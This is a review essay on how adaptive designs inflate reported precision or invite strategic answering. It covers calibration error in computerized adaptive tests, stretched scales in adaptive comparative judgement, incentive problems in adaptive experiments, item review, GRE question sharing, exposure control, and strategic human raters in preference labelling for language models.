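Wim van der Linden and Cees Glas published the first major study of the problem in adaptive tests in 2000, using a bank of 100 English items from Dutch schools. Olea, Barrada and colleagues (2012) summarise the findings in *Computerized Adaptive Testing: The Capitalization on Chance Problem*. At every level of ability, the tests used items calibrated on small samples more often, especially when the sample was only 250 people, so they relied most on the items whose properties had been estimated least precisely. In some conditions with a very large bank, such as 1,200 items for a 20-item test, the ability estimates were less accurate than with a smaller bank.

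Olea and colleagues based their simulations on a real English grammar test with 197 items and added a second bank of 788 items with similar properties. They calibrated both banks on samples of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 simulated people, using a model with a guessing parameter. With 500 people, the difficulty estimates correlated at 0.99 with the true values, but the discrimination estimates correlated at only about 0.73. The typical error in discrimination was 0.25, almost as large as the spread of the true values, 0.31.

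They then gave 20-item tests to 1,000 simulated candidates at each of nine levels of ability. When the computer picked items at random, about half of the items had overestimated discriminations, as expected. When it picked the most informative items from the larger bank, the share exceeded 90% for some candidates near the middle of the scale. There was little overstatement at the extremes, probably because few items suit those candidates, so the computer has to use whatever is available.

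For abilities between −1 and 2, the reported information was too high by 12% to 24% with a calibration sample of 1,000 and by about 30% with a sample of 500. The worst case was close to 40%. The standard error depends on the square root of the information, so 40% too much information makes the standard error about 15% too small. A test that stops when the reported standard error reaches 0.30 would have a true standard error of about 0.35, and a reliability of 0.87 rather than the reported 0.91.

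In the middle of the scale, the ability estimates had little bias, and their actual errors were about the same whatever the size of the calibration sample. A researcher who checked only the accuracy of the scores would therefore have missed the problem. At the extremes, calibration errors can also bias the scores. Fink, König and Frey (2025), in *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing*, cite earlier work that estimated this bias at 0.3 standard deviations or more, depending on the test and the item bank.

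Researchers often calculate the advantage of adaptive tests from estimated information, so some of the published advantage is illusory. Olea and colleagues quote a 2006 study in which a 10-item adaptive test appeared to give 2.4 times the information of 10 randomly chosen items, enough to match a random test of 25. If capitalization on chance had inflated the adaptive figure by 30%, the real ratio would be about 1.8, and the adaptive test would match 18 random items. That is still a large reduction in test length, and Olea and colleagues agree that adaptive tests are more reliable than fixed tests of the same length.

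Smaller calibration samples can produce much larger errors. In simulations reported in *Estimability before accuracy*, no item had a real discrimination above about 2, but the highest estimate averaged 3.45 with 100 examinees and 5.77 with 40. An item with a real discrimination of 2 and an estimate of 3.45 would seem to provide three times its real information. Adaptive benchmarks for language models are often calibrated on samples of this size. Hofmann and colleagues used 102 models, and Spagliardi and colleagues had as few as 19 for one benchmark. Most of their results compare rankings and scores, which don't depend on the reported standard error. But a benchmark that stops testing once the standard error reaches a set level could stop too early unless the calibration method limits extreme estimates.

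The danger also varies between item banks. *Item usage in a multidimensional computerized adaptive test (MCAT)* describes a bank of health questions in which the items with the highest estimated discriminations also had the largest standard errors (correlation 0.82). Yet the researchers found that penalising those items would barely have changed their ranking.

### Remedies for item banks

The simplest remedy is to ignore discrimination and pick the item whose difficulty is closest to the candidate's estimated ability. Olea and colleagues found that this almost eliminated the overstatement but made the ability estimates much less accurate. They had more success with the progressive method, which picks items almost at random at the start of a test and gives more weight to information as the test goes on. For most levels of ability, it reduced the proportion of overestimated items by 5% to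 10%, with no loss of accuracy. This was only a partial solution, since most selected items still had overestimated discriminations.

In a 2002 dissertation, Willse found that layering the bank by discrimination and matching on difficulty both gave almost unbiased estimates of the information. Willse also tried calibrating the bank twice, using one set of estimates to choose items and the other to score them. An item whose information was overestimated by chance in the first calibration is no more likely than any other to be overestimated in the second, so this excess should mostly disappear from the reported precision.

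Veldkamp and Verschoor instead reduced the information credited to each item. They ranked the bank by information and assumed that errors had inflated the values of the top items the most, so they reduced those values the most. The effect was smaller than they expected. The operational bank they used to illustrate the method had been calibrated on 41,500 people, and its errors were already small.

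A more direct solution is to treat the item properties as uncertain. A Bayesian calibration produces many plausible values of each item's discrimination and difficulty, and the computer can use all of them when it chooses an item and updates the candidate's score. If an item's discrimination might be anything from 0.9 to 1.9, the answer is less reliable evidence of the candidate's ability, so the standard error stays larger. Fink and colleagues compared this approach with two versions of a simpler correction to the ability estimate. All three reduced bias and error, particularly when the calibration was poor, and the fully Bayesian approach clearly did best. An earlier version of the method took an average of 0.015 seconds between questions, so computing time is no longer a serious objection. But an organisation with an existing test would have to rebuild its testing system to use it.

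### Ranking essays by comparing them

In comparative judgement, a judge reads two pieces of work and decides which is better, instead of marking each one. An analyst then fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the judges' decisions to get a score for each piece. Examiners use the method for work that is hard to mark with a list of criteria. A strict judge and a lenient one may disagree about whether two essays are good, but they can still agree on which is better.

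The adaptive version came out of a project at Goldsmiths, University of London. Kimbell, who helped run the project, describes it in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (2021). In 2009, 28 judges compared 357 portfolios of design work, making 3,416 comparisons, less than 6% of the possible pairs. For the first four rounds, the computer paired portfolios with the same number of wins, as in a Swiss chess tournament. After that, it estimated the portfolios' scores and looked for pairs whose scores were 0.67 apart, where the better portfolio should win about two times in three. Such a pair gives roughly 90% as much information as an evenly matched one, and judges find it easier to decide.

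The usual measure of quality is scale separation reliability (SSR), the estimated share of the spread in the scores that reflects real differences. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, give the formula

SSR = (SD² − MSE) / SD²,

where SD is the standard deviation of the estimated scores and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. The portfolio scores had a standard deviation of almost 3 and a typical standard error of 0.67. Squaring these gives about 8.9 and 0.45, so the reliability was 0.95. Other studies reported even higher values. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 geography essays, and reported a reliability of 0.97.

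### How matching stretches the scale

Suppose four essays, A, B, C and D, are equally good, so every comparison between them is a coin toss. Judges compare A with B, B with C, and C with D, three times each. By luck, A beats B twice, B beats C twice, and C beats D twice. The Bradley–Terry model gives odds of 2 to 1 at each step. Because it multiplies these odds, it predicts that A will beat D with odds of 8 to 1, although no judge has compared A with D.

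A few direct comparisons of A and D would expose the mistake, since D would win about half of them. But the computer picks pairs that seem close, and A and D now seem far apart. Picking close pairs also makes such chains more likely. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, explain that when two strong essays meet, one has to win, and the model then rates the winner very highly because it has beaten a strong opponent. The same thing happens if the essays only look strong because of earlier luck. Random pairing would include more comparisons between the top and bottom of the scale, which keep the estimates at the two ends from drifting too far apart.

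This stretching raises the SSR because it increases the spread of the scores much more than their standard errors. The standard errors stay comparatively small because the model still assumes that most comparisons were close, and close comparisons give the most information. If the typical standard error is 0.5 and the scores have a standard deviation of 1, the reliability is 0.75. If the standard deviation doubles and the standard error stays the same, the reliability rises to 0.94, although the judges know no more about the essays.

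A given set of results gives the same scores however the computer chose the pairs, as in Liu, Otter and Allenby's argument about conjoint interviews. Hamilton and Tawn explain that adaptive pairing still causes bias because it makes results that imply extreme scores more common.

Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment demonstrated the inflation with simulations in 2015. In *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, Bramley and Wheadon (2015) report that the SSR could exceed 0.8 even when the judgements were random and the ranking's true reliability was therefore zero.

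Alastair Pollitt, who had proposed the adaptive method, replied that Bramley's simulations did not represent real assessments. They mainly disagreed about how much real essays differ. If essays differ widely, a large spread of scores is genuine. Pollitt based his idea of a realistic spread on earlier adaptive studies. Bramley and his colleague Sylvia Vitello objected that this was circular, because the spread in those studies was itself in dispute.

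### An experiment with real essays

Bramley and Vitello tested this on 150 essays from the GCSE, the exam pupils in England take at 16. According to *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking*, each essay was a diary entry or blog of around 500 words. Eighteen judges compared the essays in adaptively chosen pairs, with each essay appearing about 14 times. Sixteen other judges compared them in random pairs, with each appearing about 13 times. All the judges were experienced examiners of the subject.

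The judges in the adaptive group also compared 20 of the essays in an all-play-all design, which was meant to pair every essay with every other one once. Each essay was paired with only 17 of the other 19, because one judge dropped out and the researchers excluded another, who averaged one second per decision. Since these pairs weren't chosen for being close, the results showed how far apart the 20 essays really were, and therefore how much the adaptive procedure had stretched the scale.

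The adaptive comparisons had a reported reliability of 0.97, the same as in the geography study. This fell to 0.84 after Bramley and Vitello corrected for the stretching, compared with 0.72 for random pairing. An earlier conference abstract, *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017), gave slightly lower values of 0.82 for the corrected reliability and 0.70 for random pairing.

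The stretching is visible in the standard deviation of the scores, which was 4.65 with adaptive pairing, 1.77 with random pairing and 1.52 when the researchers combined all the comparisons. If two essays are one standard deviation apart, the better one should win 99 times in 100 on the adaptive scale and 82 times in 100 on the combined scale. SSR was also higher for the adaptive data alone, with 14 judgements per essay, than for the combined data, with 31, so an analyst who trusted SSR would conclude that adding judgements had made the scores less reliable.

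Even the corrected figure of 0.84 is higher than the 0.72 from random pairing, so matching may have brought some real benefit. But the two groups had different judges, and the scores from random pairing correlated slightly better than the adaptive scores with the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essays and for a different essay by the same pupils.

### Making the pairing less adaptive

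Digital Assess, the company that ran the adaptive software, had meanwhile found a problem when it had two groups of judges rank the same essays for the International Baccalaureate. The SSR was 0.95. If that were accurate, the two groups' rankings should have correlated at about 0.95, but the correlation was 0.64.

As Kimbell recounts, Rangel-Smith and Lynch investigated this inflation for the company and published their results in 2018. They simulated 100 pieces of work over 40 rounds, with each piece appearing about once per round. The inflation was worst in the first ten rounds, and when the pieces differed little or the judges were inconsistent. They recommended a gap of at least 1.5 to 2.5 points between paired scores, instead of the original 0.67. Even then, users should not trust the SSR until after 15 rounds with the smaller gap or 12 with the larger one.

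Kimbell discussed this solution with Bramley twice in 2020. Bramley thought a gap of 1.5 was sensible and a standard deviation of 1.9 was realistic for the scores. He agreed that 15 rounds would then remove the inflation and that 20 would bring the SSR above 0.9. He also asked whether adaptivity was worth it, since random pairing gives a secure result and only takes more rounds.

A rough calculation suggests that he had a point. The information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the better piece wins. The table assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution and that the computer knows them exactly.

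| How the computer chooses pairs | Average p(1 − p), scores with SD 1.9 | Average p(1 − p), scores with SD 6.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Gap of 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Gap of 2.5 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| At random | 0.12 | 0.04 |

With a standard deviation of 1.9, the original rule gives 80% more information per comparison than random pairing, but a gap of 1.5 gives only 20% more, and a gap of 2.5 gives less than random pairing. Rangel-Smith and Lynch used a standard deviation of 6.6 for expert judges who can distinguish the pieces easily. For them, most random pairs are too one-sided to be useful, and matching helps a great deal even with a gap of 2.5. In their simulations of such judges, adaptive pairing reached a given true reliability about ten rounds sooner than random pairing. So whether adaptive pairing is worthwhile depends on the real spread of the work, which is the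 same quantity disputed earlier.

The modified software is now a commercial product called RM Compare. In *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar*, the company accepts that the inflation was real and says it has dealt with it. It points to a study of spoken language in which high SSR values coincided with good agreement between halves of the judging panel and with expert marks. But it also advises users to plan for about ten comparisons per item, watch the SSR and continue only if it is too low. This is hard to reconcile with Rangel-Smith and Lynch's advice, because ten rounds is too early to trust the SSR at either of their recommended gaps.

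### Better estimates from adaptive data

Hamilton and Tawn kept the pairing unchanged and looked for a better way to calculate the scores. Analysts already need some adjustment, because an essay that wins every comparison would otherwise get an infinite score. The most common method moves each essay's number of wins slightly towards half of its comparisons. If an essay wins 18 out of 20 against random opponents, the method subtracts 0.24 of a win. With adaptive pairing, the same essay faces strong opponents and might win only 11. The method then subtracts only 0.03 of a win, which barely lowers the score.

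Their preferred adjustment gives each essay a small imaginary record against every other essay, including those far away on the scale, that adds up to 0.3 of a win and 0.3 of a loss. This partly replaces the comparisons between distant essays that adaptive pairing leaves out. They tried several methods on Bramley and Vitello's data. The table gives the standard deviation of the resulting scores, which should be about the same in each column if a method works.

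| Method | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Bramley and Vitello reported | 4.65 | 1.77 | 1.52 |
| Common adjustment | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Imaginary record, 0.3 of a win | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| Imaginary record, 0.5 of a win | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

The imaginary record removes most of the stretching, but its best size depends on how adaptive the pairing was. With half a win, scores from adaptive pairs have about the right spread, while scores from random pairs seem too close together.

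Hamilton and Tawn therefore recommend a further correction based on simulation. The analyst treats the estimated scores as true, simulates the whole assessment many times with the same pairing rule, and measures how much the new estimates differ from the original ones. If an essay with a score of 2.0 averages 2.6 in the simulations, the procedure has probably added about 0.6, and the corrected score is 1.4. In tests with 100 simulated essays and 20 rounds of Swiss pairing, this brought the bias close to zero whichever adjustment the analyst started with. The analyst can also use the simulations to estimate how uncertain each score is.

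The correction works only if the analyst knows exactly how the computer chose the pairs. Hamilton and Tawn could not apply it to Bramley and Vitello's essays, because the details of the pairing algorithm weren't available.

*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) proposes a replacement for the SSR. Chris Wheadon, who wrote the 2015 critique with Bramley, is a co-author. The researchers estimate a full probability distribution for every score and compare the spread of the average scores with the uncertainty that remains. They also prove that the estimates converge on the true scores under adaptive pairing, provided that the computer sometimes picks a pair at random. In simulations, their measure of reliability rose along with the accuracy of the ranking. However, it still relies on the model and its prior assumptions,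 and one of their methods chooses pairs specifically to increase the separation between scores. A test with real judges, like Bramley and Vitello's, would show whether the measure is accurate outside simulations.

### Whether the ranking is still good

Stretching a scale evenly doesn't change the order of the essays on it, so an inflated SSR doesn't prove that a ranking is wrong. Kimbell cites two studies of mathematics assessment that used the same algorithm as the International Baccalaureate study. Their SSR was around 0.9, and separate groups of judges produced rankings that correlated at 0.86 and 0.87, so the rankings were sound and their reliability was only slightly overstated. The International Baccalaureate study had a higher SSR even though its ranking was much weaker.

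The surest way to tell these cases apart is to have two groups of judges work independently, then correlate the two sets of scores. *Reliability*, guidance from another comparative judgement company, No More Marking, calls the SSR contentious and recommends reporting this correlation alongside it. Hamilton and Tawn report that the company also stopped investigating its own adaptive pairing because of concerns about inflation.

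Two full groups of judges cost twice as much as one, so researchers often split a single group in half at random, correlate the scores from the two halves and repeat this many times. These correlations tend to be too low because each half has only half the data. With adaptive pairing, the halves are also not fully independent, because decisions by judges in one half helped to choose the pairs for the other.

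The SSR is more trustworthy when the pairing is not adaptive. Kinnear and colleagues reanalysed 101 sets of comparisons from many fields and concluded that the SSR can stand in for agreement between judges, but that researchers should require at least 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7. They add that many researchers now avoid adaptive pairing because of Bramley and Vitello's results.

Reported precision can be too high even with random pairing. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) notes that the SSR may also be too high when judges disagree about what makes one piece better than another. If half the judges care most about style and half about argument, the Bradley–Terry model can give precise scores that mix the two criteria and that neither half would accept.

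## When respondents answer strategically

Adaptive designs can give biased or overconfident results even when everyone answers honestly. They can also give people a reason to lie, because an answer changes which questions come later. This reason matters when money or an exam result depends on those questions. A shopper paid a flat fee for an interview has little to gain from influencing the questions.

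### A price worth exaggerating

Suppose a researcher wants to know the lowest price at which a woman would sell a lottery ticket that is worth $3 to her. In a fixed design, the researcher asks whether she would sell at each whole-dollar price from $1 to $7, then draws one of those prices at random and carries out her answer. If she says she wouldn't sell for less than $5, she gains nothing at any price, and if the researcher draws $4, she keeps a ticket worth $3 to her instead of getting $4. The design is incentive compatible because answering honestly is in her interest.

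An adaptive design can find her price in three questions by starting in the middle of the price range and halving the range each time. The researcher again picks one of her answers at random and carries it out. The table shows what she would get from each question, counting the ticket as $3.

| Price she acts on | First question | Second question | Third question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
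| $3 (honest) | offered $4, sells: $4 | offered $2, keeps: $3 | offered $3, sells: $3 | $3.33 |
| $5 | offered $4, keeps: $3 | offered $6, sells: $6 | offered $5, sells: $5 | $4.67 |
| $7 | offered $4, keeps: $3 | offered $6, keeps: $3 | offered $7, sells: $7 | $4.33 |

She gets better offers by refusing the first one, and the researcher records a price of $5 instead of $3. The example is a dollar version of one that Echenique and Prasad (2020) use in *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* to show why adaptive experiments encourage misreporting. In *Prince*, Cathleen Johnson, Aurélien Baillon and colleagues (2021) trace the problem to a 1986 paper by Harrison. Economists can't hide the procedure, because their conventions forbid deception and require them to tell participants as much as possible about the design.

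Raising the offer a dollar at a time until she sells is no better. Suppose the ticket is worth $3 to her. If she sells honestly at $3, she ends up with either $3 or a ticket she values at $3. If she holds out until $7, she has a one in seven chance of getting $7 and otherwise keeps the ticket, for an average of $3.57. Each extra dollar she holds out for raises the average, whatever the ticket is worth to her. If all respondents cared only about the average, they would all hold out until $7, and the researcher would learn nothing about how much they value the ticket.

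The same thing can happen when people place bets. In another of Echenique and Prasad's examples, a man has a dollar to spend on tickets that pay $1 if a particular event happens. Tickets for two rival events cost the same at first. The experimenter then doubles the relative price of whichever ticket he buys, to see how strongly he believes in that event. Only one round, chosen at random, counts. If he thinks the second event has a 70% chance, he earns about 61 cents on average by choosing honestly. If he first pretends to favour the other event, he can buy twice as many of the tickets he wants in the second round, and he averages about 68 cents.

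### What a guarantee of honesty costs

Echenique and Prasad's first remedy lets people exaggerate but makes the exaggeration predictable. The payment depends only on the price the woman ends up naming. She receives that price with some probability and otherwise keeps her ticket, and the probability falls steeply as the price rises. Suppose the ticket is worth $3 to her and each extra dollar cuts the probability to a third. Naming $4 gives her some chance of gaining a dollar. Naming $5 gives her a third of that chance of gaining two dollars, so $4 is her best answer. Everybody exaggerates by exactly one step, and the researcher subtracts it. The halving search then works again, so a list of 1,000 prices needs about ten questions.

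With this remedy, people with high prices have almost nothing at stake. In this example, someone who names $7 is 729 times less likely to be paid than someone who names $1. The general proof requires a stricter condition, under which the chance would fall to about a fourteenth with each extra dollar and the ratio would be more than seven million. The correction also assumes that people work out their best answer, so if someone honestly names $3, the researcher will record $2.

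A second method makes truthful answers the respondent's best strategy outright. The researcher draws up a grid of possible tastes and finds the product that would best suit each one. The respondent compares the first product with the second, the winner with the third, and so on, and receives the final winner. A false answer can only replace her favourite with something she likes less. But she has to go through the whole grid, which takes nearly 100,000 questions if there are five partworths with ten possible values each.

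For one kind of problem, Echenique and Prasad found a much cheaper method. It estimates how likely a person thinks each of n events is, and the number of questions grows roughly as

n^(3/2) · log n · log(1/ε),

where ε is the error the researcher will accept, provided that the permitted gain from lying isn't much smaller than ε. Halving ε adds a fixed number of questions, whereas on a grid it multiplies them. The guarantee is weaker, since it says only that lying is very unlikely to gain the person more than a small amount. All these results also assume that an honest person never makes a mistake, so they don't cover the noisy answers that adaptive conjoint methods have to deal with.

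### Fixing the rewarded question in advance

Prince, Johnson and colleagues' method, removes the motive to answer strategically by choosing the rewarded question before the interview starts. Each participant draws and keeps a sealed envelope that describes one complete choice, such as between a mug and €4.20. The experimenter then asks which option to give the participant if the envelope contains a particular choice. At the end, they open the envelope together and the experimenter follows the participant's instructions. If the woman's envelope offers her $4 for her ticket, no answer can raise the offer to $6, and asking for $5 would lose her the sale.

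In an adaptive interview, the participant's answers may not determine the choice in the envelope, in which case the participant chooses on the spot. The experimenters also have to describe the possible contents of the envelopes truthfully but broadly, because participants have no reason to answer carefully about a choice they know can't be in their envelope.

Johnson and colleagues tried this on a series of questions that would otherwise be easy to exploit. Suppose one gamble has a top prize of €50 and a consolation prize of €20, and a second gamble, with the same odds, has a consolation prize of €10. The participant says what top prize would make the second gamble as attractive as the first. If she says €70, then €70 replaces €50 in the next question. If the experimenter paid out a random question at the end, she could say €100 instead and put larger prizes into all the later gambles.

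Eighty students answered questions of this kind with envelopes, and nine of them played for real money. Earlier answers settled the choice in eight of the nine envelopes, so the method works in practice. But the experiment had no group paid in the old way, so it can't show how much people would have exaggerated without the envelopes. Another 54 students answered hypothetically, and their answers were noisier but otherwise much the same.

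A separate experiment with 51 students compared Prince with the usual random payment. One question, which each student saw twice, offered two lotteries, one of which was clearly better once the probabilities were taken into account. Students paid in the usual way picked the worse lottery an average of 1.42 times out of two. Those with envelopes picked it 1.00 times, which is better but no better than choosing at random. In a second test, choices under Prince were closer than those under random payment to the choices people make when they face only a single decision, but two other payment methods came closer still. These results suggest that people understand the envelopes better than random payment, but neither test measured strategic answering, since no answer could change a later question.

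### Is it enough that nobody understands the algorithm?

Designers of adaptive experiments usually argue that their algorithms are too complicated to game. DEEP and DOSE, for example, tailor gambles and delayed payments to each person. To gain by lying, a participant would have to predict how each answer changes the estimates and which question the computer would pick next. Johnson and colleagues accept that this makes profitable lying practically impossible, but they object that participants can't check this and have to trust the experimenter that answering honestly is in their interest.

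The objection is serious because people can distort their answers without gaining from it. Johnson and colleagues cite research on magical thinking and the illusion of control, in which people believe they can influence things they can't. Some strategies also need no knowledge of the algorithm. Anyone who has haggled over a price knows to refuse the first offer, and in the ticket example that alone raises the average from $3.33 to $4 or more.

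Ding (2007) took another approach, estimating each person's preferences from all their answers and using the estimate to choose their reward. The reward no longer depends directly on any one question, but participants again have to trust a calculation they can't follow. Prince is easier to trust, but researchers have to prepare envelopes for every session and anticipate which choices might come up.

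Echenique and Prasad prove what a calculating participant would gain by steering an adaptive experiment, but they don't show how often participants try to, and Prince's experiments don't measure attempts either. The case for protecting against steering is strongest when the rewards are large and the adaptive rule is simple enough to guess.

### Candidates who can hold back

A test candidate can deliberately perform below their ability but not above it. Deb and Stewart (2018), in *Optimal adaptive testing*, give the example of a job applicant who feigns ignorance of a topic to avoid follow-up questions. In their model, an examiner sets a series of tasks and then passes or fails the candidate, who wants only to pass. Trying hard is no burden to the candidate, so any holding back is purely strategic.

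They prove that the examiner needn't worry if two conditions hold. First, every candidate who deserves to pass must be at least as good at every task as every candidate who doesn't. Second, one task must be the most informative, meaning roughly that success on it is the strongest evidence that a candidate deserves to pass and failure is the strongest evidence that they don't. The examiner should then set that kind of task every time and pass anyone who succeeds often enough, and the candidate should always try.

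When the first condition fails, the most informative task can be the wrong one. In one of their examples, there are three kinds of candidate and time for a single task:

| Share of candidates | Deserve to pass? | Chance of success, task 1 | Chance of success, task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | yes | 50% | 35% |
| 20% | yes | 20% | 50% |
| 50% | no | 40% | 40% |

Task 1 is more informative than task 2, since an examiner could reproduce the results of task 2 by adding random noise to those of task 1. If everyone tried to succeed, the best rule for task 1 would be to pass the candidates who fail it, which would pass 31% of all candidates rightly and 30% wrongly. But once candidates know the rule, they all fail on purpose and they all pass. If the examiner instead passes those who succeed at task 1, 19% pass rightly and 20% wrongly, which is worse than passing no one. The same rule for task 2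 gives 20.5% and 20%, so the examiner does best with the less informative task.

A test of a single ability meets the first condition, because a more able candidate has a better chance on every item, but it usually doesn't meet the second. If two items have the same discrimination, success is more informative on the harder one and failure is more informative on the easier one, so neither item is the most informative in this sense. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an ordinary adaptive test, in which difficulty varies. Deb and Stewart show that when no task is clearly the most informative and there are more than two kinds of candidate, the examiner may do better with a test that leads some candidates to perform below their ability.

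### Failing first and revising later

Most adaptive tests don't let candidates go back and change their answers. Candidates dislike this, and it can raise their anxiety and stop them from correcting slips. The rule is meant to prevent a strategy that Wainer described in 1993, in which a candidate deliberately gets every item wrong so that the computer gives easier and easier ones, then goes back and answers them all correctly.

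In *Comparison of Algorithms that Allow Item Review in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2018) simulated 10,000 candidates taking a 30-item test from a bank of more than 1,000 items. They also simulated a lower-effort version in which the candidate first answers at random. The table gives the average gain and the typical error on the usual ability scale. When candidates answered honestly and could not review their answers, the average gain was 0.00 and the typical error was 0.22.

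| Review allowed | Gain, failing on purpose | Error, failing on purpose | Gain, random clicking | Error, random clicking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| Up to five changes, with rescoring | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Within two blocks of 15 items | −0.01 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Within three blocks of 10 items | −0.01 | 0.28 | −0.01 | 0.27 |
| Within six blocks of 5 items | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.23 |

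With unlimited review, scores rose only slightly on average but became almost useless. Able candidates tended to gain and weak ones to lose. Limiting review to the current block of five items prevented nearly all the damage and still let candidates fix slips.

Gershon and Bergstrom (1995), in *CAT and Test-Wiseness*, had reached the opposite conclusion about who benefits. In their analysis, able candidates always lose, and weaker ones gain at most 0.2 logits (a logit is one unit of ability when every item's discrimination is 1). A candidate who accidentally leaves the test before revising could lose eight logits or more.

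The two results probably differ because of how the test scores a perfect set of answers. Suppose a candidate of ability 2 answers wrongly on purpose at first and so gets 30 items with a difficulty of −2 and a discrimination of 1. On revision, they have a 58% chance of getting all 30 right. Cui and colleagues used maximum likelihood and set the score for a perfect test at 3.5, well above this candidate's ability. One wrong answer would lower the estimate to 1.37. A Bayesian estimate with a standard normal prior would be only 1.19 even for a perfect test, because the items were so easy. *Can Examinees Use a Review Option to Obtain Positively Biased Ability Estimates* (Vispoel, Rocklin and colleagues, 1999) found both inflated and deflated scores in simulated and live tests, depending partly on the estimation method.

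In a subtler strategy, which Kingsbury described in 1996, the candidate uses the difficulty of the next item as a clue. If it seems easier, the last answer was probably wrong, so the candidate goes back and changes it. In Cui and colleagues' simulation, this gained 0.05 under every review rule, including the small blocks. Ruling out one of five options raises the chance of a lucky guess only from 20% to 25%. The simulated candidates also recognised every drop in difficulty of at least 0.5, but a 2002 experiment found that real people are not very good at this. However, someone who can already rule out another option gains slightly more from the clue.

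### Memorised questions

Sharing items helps candidates much more than either of these tricks, and there is firm evidence that they have done it. The first warning came from Kaplan, a test-preparation company whose clients had told it that lists of questions from the computerized Graduate Record Examination (GRE) were available. The Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994) reports that Kaplan sent 20 employees to take the test once each and remember what they could. Together they recalled 70% to 80% of the questions.

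ETS, which ran the GRE, suspended the computer version for a week and said it would show each question to a smaller proportion of candidates. It also sued Kaplan. An ETS representative told The Daily Pennsylvanian that the question pools were too large for anyone to have cheated by memorising, but promised more pools and hundreds of extra questions (*ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999*, 1995). FairTest, a group that campaigns against the misuse of tests, reports in *ETS and Test Cheating* that ETS's president later conceded under oath that one or two good memorisers could have given a substantial advantage to someone who took the test after them.

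Kaplan had shown that cheating was possible. When the lawsuit ended in 1998, with Kaplan paying $150,000, the judge found that some questions had come up often enough to allow it. But Kaplan said it had no concrete evidence that cheating was widespread, according to *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* (Viadero, 1998).

That evidence came a few years later. Candidates in China, South Korea and Taiwan had been posting memorised GRE questions on websites, and an unknown number of them raised their verbal scores sharply, according to The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002).

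Adaptivity was only part of the cause, because the computer version of the GRE also ran almost daily and reused its questions, while the paper version took place four times a year with new questions each time. A rule that always picks the most informative item does keep returning to the same few, although ETS had argued that tailoring the test to each candidate would protect it, since no two people would see the same set. Eggen (2001), in *Overexposure and underexposure of items in computerized adaptive testing*, simulated a Dutch mathematics test with a bank of 680 items. The computer never used 454 of them, and it gave the most used one to 68% of candidates. When it chose the items that were most informative at the pass mark, 22 items appeared in every test.

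### Exposure control

Test makers limit this overuse with exposure control. The best-known method, by Sympson and Hetter, separates selecting an item from presenting it. Suppose no item may appear in more than 20% of tests, and simulations show that the computer selects a certain item for 60% of candidates. The test maker gives that item a parameter of 0.20/0.60, or one third. Each time the computer selects the item, it presents it with a probability of one third and otherwise moves on to another.

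Those other items now come up more often and may exceed the limit too. The test maker therefore repeats the simulation, typically with about 1,000 tests each time, and adjusts the parameters until the most popular item stays close to 20%. According to Eggen, at least as many items as the longest test requires must keep a parameter of 1, so that the computer can't run out of items. A simpler method picks at random from the several best items. According to *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing*, this method stops similar candidates from getting identical items but may not keep every item below a set limit.

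All of these methods sometimes make the computer pass over the best item. *A comparative study of item exposure control methods in computerized adaptive testing* (2003) found a clear trade-off between controlling exposure and precision. The loss of precision can be small. In *Improving item pool utilization for health professions examinations*, the typical error was 0.204 when the computer always chose the most informative item and 0.210 when it layered the items by discrimination to spread use over the bank. The loss is far larger when all items are used equally. In Eggen's mathematics test, random selection used every item about equally but needed 33.7 items per candidate instead of 27.6, and the share of correct pass–fail decisions fell from 95% to 91%.

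Even a strict limit on how often each item appears doesn't stop an organised group. If an item appears in 20% of tests, the chance that at least one of 20 memorisers sees it is 99%. With a limit of 5%, the chance is still 64%. Exposure control reduces the number of people each stolen item helps, but the test maker also has to keep replacing items.

### Raters of model answers

Raters may answer strategically to influence how the finished model behaves, or to earn their fee with as little effort as possible. Preference questions have no correct answers to steal, and raters don't usually receive the response they choose as a prize.

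*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains the first motive with a result from 2024. When developers pool labels from people with different tastes, the reward model in effect ranks answers by a Borda count, in which an answer scores a point each time a rater prefers it to another. Borda counts are easy to manipulate. Suppose two raters prefer answer A to B and B to C, while three others prefer B to A and A to C. If each rater compares every pair honestly, B gets 8 points, A gets 7 and C gets none. If the two supporters of A falsely say they prefer C to B, B drops to 6 and A wins.

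*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that two methods designed for raters with different preferences are open to this kind of manipulation. One, MaxMin-RLHF, trains the model to do as well as possible for whichever rater it serves worst. Under the other, Pessimistic Social Welfare, a single strategic rater can in the worst case reduce the benefit to everyone almost to zero, even when the developers have collected very many labels. The proof doesn't establish how often such cases arise, or whether any rater has tried it. Raters have a motive to manipulate even when the developer chooses all the comparisons in advance, but adaptive selection would add to it if a rater's early labels determined which answers people compared next.

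Respondents can save effort without understanding the algorithm, and some do. In Bramley and Vitello's essay study, the judge who averaged one second per decision can't have read the essays. Developers can guard against this by mixing in golden questions, which are comparisons whose answers they already know, and paying a bonus only to raters who get them right.

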